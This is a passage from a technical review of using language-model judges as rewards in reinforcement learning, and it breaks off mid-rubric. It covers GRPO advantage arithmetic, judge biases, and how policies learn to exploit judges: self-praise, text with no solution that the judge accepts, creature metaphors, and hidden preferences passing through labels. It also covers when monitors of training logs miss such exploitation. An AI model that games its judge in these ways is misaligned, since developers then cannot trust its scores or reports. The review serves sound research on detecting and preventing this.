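Take a hard question that the policy gets wrong eight times out of eight. With an outcome check the group is tied, so the policy learns nothing from it. To get some use out of such questions, a developer adds a judge's plausibility score, between 0 and 1, but multiplies it by 0.2 so that correctness will dominate. The reward is now

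r = c + 0.2v

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and v is the plausibility score. When every c is 0, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (0.2vᵢ − 0.2v̄) / (0.2σᵥ) = (vᵢ − v̄) / σᵥ

with v̄ the group's mean plausibility and σᵥ its standard deviation. The 0.2 cancels, and so would 0.01.

The next table is a worked example using one set of plausibility scores for eight answers. In the third column, all eight are wrong. In the fourth, only the two with middling plausibility are right.

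| Plausibility | 0.2 × plausibility | Advantage, none right | Advantage, two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | +1.75 | −0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | +0.87 | −0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | +0.44 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | +1.72 (right) |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | +1.72 (right) |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.44 | −0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.87 | −0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −1.75 | −0.76 |

When the group has two right answers, the weight works as the developer intended. Training still makes the most plausible wrong answer less likely, and plausibility accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the advantages. When the group has no right answers, plausibility accounts for all of the variance. Training then makes the most plausible wrong answer more likely, with an advantage of +1.75, which is slightly larger than a right answer gets in the first group.

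How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the questions. A policy with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, as worked out earlier, but one with a 25% success rate does so in only 10%. The judge's preferences therefore determine most of the updates on the hardest questions. Plausibility also determines the update when all eight answers are right, which happens in 43% of groups for a policy with a 90% success rate. In those groups it can't reward an error, but it can keep changing the policy's style long after the policy has learned the task.

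The updates may still be useful. If the more plausible wrong answers are closer to being right, the policy gets guidance that the outcome check didn't provide. But if their mistakes are only harder to spot, the policy learns to hide mistakes. A judge's agreement with the answer key across all answers doesn't show which is happening, because it can be high even when the judge ranks wrong answers badly.

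Dropping the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the intended weight. The bias remains, but the most plausible wrong answer in the all-wrong group then gets an advantage of +0.08, about a ninth of the +0.75 that a right answer gets in the mixed group.

### Partial credit without a judge

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a pass-or-fail reward with a partial-credit one in physics. Both runs started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that reads images as well as text, and trained on 2,268 problems with sixteen attempts at each. The optimiser was a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation in the same way. The binary reward was an ordinary answer match with a 1% tolerance for numbers. The dense reward started from the same check and added four smaller terms:

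- 0.10 for putting any answer in the marked box
- 0.15 if a program recognised all the units in the solution
- 0.20 for at least one properly written fraction
- −0.25 if the answer broke a conservation law, on the problems with the necessary annotations

The total could not exceed 1. All of these terms are hand-written rules, so the comparison tests density without a model judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the trained models' open-ended answers against reference solutions, which gave these percentages:

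| Benchmark | Before training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended part | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

The binary reward scored higher than partial credit on three of the four benchmarks, by 8.9, 6.4 and 4.9 points, and 0.7 points lower on the fourth. On two multiple-choice tests, partial credit scored higher by up to 0.6 points.

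Yang traces the difference to how the dense reward reorders attempts. It changed the ranking of 14.3% of the pairs of attempts within groups, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers. One worked example has eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are right, and each earns the maximum of 1 under either reward. The four wrong ones earn different amounts of partial credit:

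| Wrong attempt | Partial credit | Advantage, binary | Advantage, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

(These dense advantages use the formula given earlier. The ones Yang prints, such as −0.55 for the top row, don't follow from the listed rewards.) Because its solution contains a fraction, an answer more than twice the correct value gets less than half the penalty of one that narrowly misses the tolerance. The extra terms make more distinctions, but mostly about presentation.

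Yang also filtered out problems that the model always or never solved, which should have removed many of the groups in which presentation alone would have determined the update. Partial credit still did worse, and the gap might have been larger with less filtering.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used one run per reward. The largest difference in the table is on PhysReason, one of the least stable benchmarks. When Yang ran the binary version twice more, its PhysReason scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The scores on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A varied by less than two points, which makes those gaps more convincing. Yang did not remove the four terms one at a time to find out which of them lowered the scores.

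Density itself is not necessarily harmful. When Kim and Yun rewarded individual proof steps using Lean, which checks each step accurately, the extra detail usually helped. Yang's rules check for features that good solutions tend to have, but bad solutions can have them too. *Physics-R1* therefore shows that a dense reward can mislead a policy even without a judge if the added detail is too loosely related to quality.

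### Passing a preference through one-bit labels

Even a sparse signal can carry a judge's bias. The most direct evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a model that had been told to love a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, each of which could hold hundreds of bits, and a second model trained on those sequences came to favour the same animal.

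In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) limited the judge's feedback to one bit per comparison. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five continuations of a short list of numbers. A second copy, acting as judge, was told that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The researchers calculated how much more probability the judge assigned to each continuation with those instructions than with a neutral prompt. They labelled the continuation with the highest difference as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then trained the neutral copy on up to 30,000 such pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

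As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so any difference between the two models must come from the labels. They asked both models to choose a favourite from five animals, using fifty versions of the question. The normally trained model gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the swapped model did on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions, and 52% for pandas, the last of which is no better than chance.

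Reducing the signal from hundreds of bits to one didn't shrink the effect in proportion. Compared with a control model, the DPO labels raised the preference for cats by 5.47 on the paper's scale, and training on the biased model's own number sequences raised it by 6.52. The labels had the larger effect for lions (9.51 against 1.40) but almost no effect for pandas (0.29 against 4.64). The training methods also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

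A second round, in which the trained models wrote new sequences for the judge to label, did not consistently amplify the effect. The gap between the normal and swapped models grew for all three animals under ordinary fine-tuning and shrank for all three under DPO.

The set-up was also unusually favourable to the judge. Each label is one bit, but choosing the best and worst of five continuations means picking one of twenty ordered pairs, which can carry up to 4.3 bits. The researchers used the judge to find the comparisons that would show its bias most clearly. They then subtracted the neutral score to remove nearly everything else that affects a judge's opinion, which no ordinary training pipeline does.

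A more realistic judge had much less influence. Magistrali and colleagues had the judge read two continuations and name the one it preferred. When the judge's bias came only from its instructions, the normally trained model favoured the target animal more than the swapped model did on 0%, 12% and 34% of questions. These figures are below half, so any shift was away from the target animal. When the preference was trained into the judge's weights, the figures rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but the figure for cats was only 2%.

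### A hidden preference in GRPO scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed both of these advantages. They used the judge's full score as the reward, without subtracting a neutral score or selecting extreme pairs. They trained the policy only on its own answers, using a standard version of GRPO with groups of eight, for 80 steps.

The policy had to write a list of either invented words or numbers such as 3.14, and was not allowed to include animal names. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to the text. Two policies (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B), two ways of giving the judge its preference (instructions or fine-tuning), two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, which Kim and Choi call cells.

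Training changes a policy's opinion of animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's preference. Kim and Choi therefore ran everything in pairs. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one judge preferred, say, sloths and the other lemurs. After training, the researchers measured how much more probable "sloth" was than "lemur" as an answer to forty questions about preferences:

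S = ½ [(change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge)]

B is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over the questions. If S is positive, each policy has moved towards its own judge's animal relative to the other policy.

In two cells, the starting policy broke the list rules too often for the experiment to work. Of the remaining 46, Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 may be a fluke. Another cell narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 moved in the judge's direction, and six used lists of numbers, which contain no letters. The other 28 cells gave no clear result, although each cell had 8 to 28 pairs of runs.

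The effects were small. A typical S of 0.035 means that the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed by a factor of 1.07 between the paired runs. If one policy were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, the other would choose sloths 51.7% of the time. In the established cells, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. These shifts rarely changed the policy's written answers. The researchers sampled answers in twelve cells and found a change in the animal chosen in two, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

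A list of nonsense words can affect a preference for sloths because the same weights produce both. To a first approximation, one training step changes S by

ΔS ≈ η × Σ d(c) k(c), summed over the lists c that the policy wrote

where η is the learning rate. The term d(c) is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give list c, and k(c) is how much the preference for sloths over lemurs rises when list c becomes more likely. Transfer needs the two to line up. The judges in the word cells gave slightly higher scores to strings that shared letters with their own animal's name, and making such strings more likely can also make the name more likely. In the number cells, mentioning an animal shifted the judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

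Much of the effect seems to come from having the animal's name in the judge's instructions, so "preference" may be too strong a word for some of it. When Kim and Choi told the judge that it hated an animal, it favored largely the same numbers as when they told it that it loved the animal. Transfer still occurred in three of six cells, compared with five under the instructions to love the animal.

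To find out which part of the reward was responsible, the researchers had both judges score every list and rebuilt the reward as

r = m + αs

where m is the mean of the two scores and s is half the difference between them, with its sign set by the run's own judge. With α = 1 this is the original reward. With α = 0 both runs receive the same reward. In two cells, moving from 1 to 0 lowered S by 0.107 and 0.084 and eliminated the transfer, while the policies changed as much overall and kept to the list format just as well. Some of that result was inevitable, because identical rewards leave only chance to separate the runs. It is still informative that s made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. A judge's scores can consist almost entirely of ordinary, shared judgments and still pass on a preference contained in the small remainder.

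Making the scores coarser didn't stop the preference from transferring either. In the same two cells, Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values that kept only their order. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 15.3 bits, or 1.9 bits per attempt. The change had no detectable effect on transfer, though with only eight pairs of runs per cell, the test could have missed a modest reduction.

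Changing the judge mattered far more. No cell met the criterion for transfer with judges from the other model family, and neither did any of sixteen combinations that used judges with 8 billion parameters, including some from the policy's own family. Those judges' scores did contain the preference, but it raised the scores of different lists than it did when the judge was a copy of the policy. On the same set of lists, the two patterns had a correlation of at most 0.12. The scores therefore pushed the policy in a direction that had little to do with its own preference for the animal.

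The comparisons across families may have missed some transfer, because they used only eight pairs of runs per cell, while every established result used at least sixteen. Pooling all the cells gives stronger evidence, and the effect was clearly larger when the judge was a copy of the policy. Using a different model as the judge therefore gives developers some protection against this kind of hidden preference. It doesn't protect against a bias towards length or a confident tone, because any policy can write long or confident text, whatever its weights.

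Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to value being rude, harsh or persuasive, using forty pairs of runs in each of twelve cells. By the final step, six cells showed transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. In the strongest case, a Qwen policy came to describe itself as harsher after writing lists of invented words for a judge that valued harshness. But where the policy's choice of answer shifted, it moved by at most one percentage point. The experiments used small models and lasted only 80 steps, so they don't establish how far the transfer would go in a longer run.

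No experiment covered here varied the density of a single judge's feedback across a wide range, so the claim that a sparser signal transmits bias more slowly rests mainly on the bit count. There is firmer evidence that a sparse signal can still transmit bias, since preferences passed through one-bit labels and bare rankings. Asking the same judge for less also reduces what the policy learns about quality. Suppose a rubric supplies three bits about quality and one about tone per attempt, and a coarser verdict from the same judge supplies a quarter of each. The policy then needs four times as many attempts to receive as much information about quality as the rubric gave, and those attempts also supply as much information about tone as the rubric did.

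## Which of a judge's preferences end up in the trained model?

A judge's preferences can reach the policy even through one-bit labels, so making the feedback less detailed won't reliably keep them out. A developer therefore needs to know what the judge prefers and which of those preferences the policy picks up in training. Most of the evidence is about what judges prefer, because testing a judge on fixed answers takes much less compute than training a policy on its scores. But these tests predict the effects of training poorly, because a policy can go a whole run without learning to exploit an obvious flaw in the judge, or can turn a slight preference into a habit.

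### Length and formatting

The best-known bias is a preference for long answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reviews older studies in which reward models from the early years of training on human feedback favoured length, and chat judges favoured it more than people did.

More recent judges differ in their preferences for length and formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The length score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The formatting score comes from pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other in plain prose.

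| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's preference for the shorter answer is weak evidence of a reversal. Its score of −0.12 means that the shorter answer won six more of the 50 comparisons than the longer one, which could be chance. The judges' preference for markdown is harder to dismiss, and better readability doesn't explain it. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

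Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length preference in 21 judges. Across 2,391 pairs of real chatbot answers, the correlation between length difference and verdict was never much above 0.01. Their judges included Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two that most preferred longer answers in Soumik's test, so the disagreement must come from the method. Real answers usually differ in quality as well as length, and quality may determine most verdicts, whereas Soumik's pairs differed in little except length. The answers in a GRPO group all come from one policy, so they may be more like Soumik's pairs. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions, and others might give different results.

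The content of the extra words also matters, because a judge may penalize padding, and a test can easily miss that. The benchmark on which Lukassen and colleagues based their tests pads only the worse of two answers. A bias against padding then pushes the judge toward the right verdict, so the bias doesn't show. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer in 500 pairs.

Judges from 2026 still tend to rank longer answers higher, even when nobody has added padding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote it. The longer answers presumably contained more medical information. If so, training on judges like these could reward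 a policy for including more information than the user needs.

The policy, by contrast, can't learn position bias, because it doesn't control the order in which a program shows its answers to the judge. If the order is random, this bias only adds noise. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, though most recent judges are much less biased.

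All these tests look for biases that somebody already suspected. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. A helper model rewrites the worse of two answers to trigger a known bias, collects the judge's mistakes and the judge's explanations of them, and proposes new biases that might account for the mistakes. The program keeps a proposed bias if rewriting answers to trigger it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test set. It kept 48 biases for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 27 for the 7B model and 19 for the 14B model. Any increase in errors was enough, so some of these biases probably passed by chance, but the method gives developers a list of possible biases to investigate.

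### Separating self-preference from good judgement

A judge that keeps choosing its own answers may be biased, or it may write better answers. Ansari and colleagues separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

Rank 1 is best, so D is positive when a model ranks its own answer higher than the others rank the same answer. The judges didn't know who had written what. D averaged +1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, four of which appear here. (The average ranks follow from the win rates and D.)

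| Judge | Comparisons its own answer won | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The win rate alone is misleading because it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. It would make Opus 5 look the most biased and the Qwen models only modestly biased, although the other judges also placed Opus 5's answers near the top and both Qwen models overrated their own weak answers. D can also understate or overstate bias. Since the other judges already ranked Opus 5's answers second on average, its D could hardly have exceeded 1, however biased it was. And if a judge is right about its own answer while the other seven are wrong, D still counts the difference as bias. Physicians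 hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and tried to equalise quality. Each of 20 models chose between its own answer and another model's answer that had almost the same score from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the researchers then subtracted how often the judge consistently chose a designated answer when it had written neither.

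Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly disfavoured them, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three with no clear preference, looks neutral only because it rarely made the same choice in both orders. It did so 0.7% of the time for its own answers and 0.7% for the baseline.

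These results show that self-preference isn't universal, but they don't contradict those of Ansari and colleagues, because the models, questions and baselines all differed. The negative scores may also be misleading. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a model's answers, the pairs aren't really equal, and a model that correctly chooses the alternative appears biased against itself.

Neither method fully separates a judge's preference for its own work from a taste for features that its work has. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them will appear self-preferring under both methods. There is good evidence that much of self-preference is a taste of this kind. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses trusted judgements to control for quality, and found that rewriting the answers in another style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some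 self-preference remained, so content may matter too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, which left no style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection.

Chae and colleagues could restore a bias by labelling a selection as the judge's own, whether or not it was. But in the medical study, naming each answer's author slightly lowered the average D, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding names therefore offers little protection in training, where the judge is rarely told whose answer it is reading anyway. A policy can get the bonus by writing in the style the judge likes.

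Choosing a judge from the same model family as the policy may not help either. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family's two models 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. That average includes models' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't show how a judge would rank only the other model in its family. The effect also varies by family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge chose its own family's outputs 2.78 percentage points less often than other judges did.

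### Adding one known bias to a judge

Tracing a trained habit back to a particular bias is difficult, because a real judge has many biases at once and nobody can measure the true quality of an open-ended answer exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this easier by adding a bias of their own. Their set-up, CHERRL, uses the reward

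r = c + 0.5b

where c is the score from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on r, while the researchers also track c to see whether the answers are really improving. The ordinary judge isn't perfect, but its errors are the same in the runs with and without the bonus. Because the bonus sits outside the rubric, these runs don't test errors in the marking criteria themselves.

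Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as the policy with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tested four features (particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format) on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It didn't learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the format in health answers, perhaps because it almost never did either before training.

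The onset in the table is the step at which the policy was both earning a noticeable bonus and using the feature in many of its top-scoring answers. The last column gives the score on a benchmark for the same kind of task.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Untrained model | | | 31.7 |
| Instructions | No bonus | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
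| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Untrained model | | | 42.8 |
| Health | No bonus | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with good work early in training, before the policy exploits it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose 20% of good answers praise themselves and 32% of bad ones do. The odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for good answers and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 for bad ones, so the odds ratio is 0.25/0.47 = 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if c was above 0.5.

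Within each task, the policy first exploited the features with the highest odds ratios, probably because reinforcing good answers also reinforces whatever tends to appear in them. If a feature mostly appears in bad answers, the rest of the reward counteracts its bonus, and the feature takes much longer to spread. The pattern was the same with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0. However, the evidence comes from only six cases and one small policy.

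Self-praise appeared last but did the most damage, leaving the model well below its untrained score on both benchmarks. This resembles what Egashira and colleagues found in arithmetic, where rewarding phrases from bad answers either did almost nothing or destroyed the skill. Anyone who stopped these runs at step 400 would have seen no sign of trouble. The two combinations that the policy never exploited might also have needed more steps.

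After onset, most of the features spread quickly, and their frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use each feature, it used the words every time, the blessings 99% of the time and the self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. A preference that is hard for the policy to satisfy therefore spreads slowly even after onset.

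A second model judge may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, versus 8.5 without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grader also favors self-praise.

The problem was easier to see in the training logs. An agent that compared answers from early and late in training, without seeing c or b, located five of the six onsets to within 16 steps and the slow format case to within 82. Simpler monitors that read a few answers from one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with self-praise can look normal, and the problem becomes obvious only when nearly every answer ends that way.

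### Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

CHERRL used artificial biases and a large bonus. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied flaws that real judges already have. Some judges meant to compare an answer with a reference also accept text that contains no solution. Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of such text from earlier work and investigated which one a policy would exploit first.

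Their prediction multiplies two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

A flaw's exposure is N × p × FPR, the number of rewards it would bring in at each training step. N is the number of answers per step (256 here), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain only the kind of text the judge wrongly accepts, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that text. If one kind of text makes up 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3.1. If another kind makes up only 0.3% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is 0.7. The policy is therefore more likely to exploit the first flaw, even though the judge accepts the second kind of text three times as often.

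The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of these texts on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers). Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they varied which kinds got which share. They then trained the policy on maths problems with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs covered seven judges, and 12 of the runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

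Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited a flaw, as one would expect if it needs a fairly fixed number of rewards to learn how. The flaws that took hold were rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold first in the main runs.

Overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited it in one run of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but also more likely to accept empty ones.

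The policy exploited a judge on hard problems, in 12 of 21 runs, but never on easy ones. GRPO's formula helps explain this, because it gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems, so an accepted trick had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. The easy problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

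Fixing one flaw may not help much. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the originally exploited flaw blocked, the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, not the last. In several runs, the policy moved on to a second flaw that the judge accepted more often. This happens because once nearly every answer in a group uses the same trick, only a more reliable trick earns an above-average reward.

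Six further runs tested the prediction under demanding conditions. They used only two kinds of text, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers recorded their forecasts before training. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome of every run. But the evidence comes from one small policy that had to learn the tricks in fine-tuning first. None of the three control runs without that step ended in exploitation, so the study doesn't show how often a policy would pick up such habits naturally.

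Exposure and the odds ratio apply to different kinds of flaw. Text that replaces the solution competes with real answers from the start, so its spread depends on how often it earns a reward. A tone or a favourite word can appear in a good answer and spread along with it. This second kind of flaw may be harder to notice because the answers keep improving as it spreads.

### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

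*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a habit of the second kind: OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company saw little reason for alarm at first, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for a cause.

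ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the instructions for one option, "Nerdy", called for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with it as without it.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, not mentions of creatures, but a creature metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

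The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Training applied this reward only when those instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Mentions were still much rarer without the instructions because they had started from a much lower level.

Reusing model answers as training data probably made the problem worse. Developers use some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text directly. If the reward has made goblins more common, more of the examples contain them. A model trained on those examples then uses the word more often before its own reinforcement learning begins, which gives any reward that favours goblins more to reinforce. In Lyu and colleagues'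 terms, reusing the answers can unintentionally raise p, which they raised deliberately through fine-tuning.

OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove that the loop caused the increase, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the faulty reward may still have been in use. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the reused data.

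OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to mention creatures. The case is better evidence about real training than any of the experiments with planted biases. However, OpenAI doesn't say how it calculated the personality reward, and an audit after the fact can't isolate causes as an experiment can. The case was also easy to investigate, because people notice goblins and a program can count them. A slight increase in confidence or flattery could spread in the same way and would be much harder to find.

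### Does training pull a policy towards its judge's own style?

If judges favour text like their own, a policy trained on a judge's scores should gradually start to write like that judge. There is little direct evidence for this. Kim and Choi's hidden animal preferences passed more easily between copies of one model, but these were tiny shifts in the policy's preferences, not its writing style. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour "student" models related to them, such as models trained on text the judge had written. Those models learned by imitating the judge's text, so the finding doesn't show what effect training on a judge's scores would have.

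*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which a policy judged itself. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about each moral dilemma in a series taken from classic novels. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the arguments that won more often earned higher rewards. The judge shared the policy's weights, so it changed along with the policy.

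The researchers tracked 101 features of the writing and compared the model's answers on its first and second passes through the dilemmas. The answers became more commanding, with words such as "must" and "should" rising by about one standard deviation while "because" and "though" became rarer. Of the features that changed consistently, half had a clear statistical link to the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction associated with higher reward. A few features, including bullet points, became more common despite being associated with lower reward, so the judge's preferences explain much of the change but not all.

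The more commanding style carried over to other tasks, but the model's judgement did not improve. Its advice became much more direct, and on ambiguous moral questions, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable dropped from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a situation slightly more often. Self-judged training can also reward convincing wrong answers, which is the subject of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026).

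This experiment shows a policy adopting the style its judge rewards, which differs from the style its judge writes in. The policy and the judge were the same model, so the policy started out writing like its judge, and training moved it away from that style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the policy with a fixed or unrelated judge, and they point out that any judge of argument quality might have produced the same commanding tone.

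To test properly whether a policy picks up its judge's writing style, researchers could train copies of one policy with judges from several model families, using the same prompts and instructions, and then measure whether each copy's writing moved closer to its own judge's than to the other judges'. Nobody seems to have published such a test. For now, the better-supported expectation is that a policy will learn whatever its judge rewards and it can easily produce, whether or not the judge writes that way.

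## Do rubrics reduce a judge's bias or let more of it in?

Developers often use rubrics to reduce a judge's bias. A judge that favors confident prose has little chance to reward it when the question is narrow, such as whether the answer gives the right dose. But the judge can get each question wrong, and the policy gets no reward for qualities that the rubric leaves out.

### From marks to a reward

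In the notation of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward for an answer is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summed over all criteria j

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. One of the paper's rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. Three of its seven criteria are:

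- the answer applies the standard formula for the total amount needed (weight 5)
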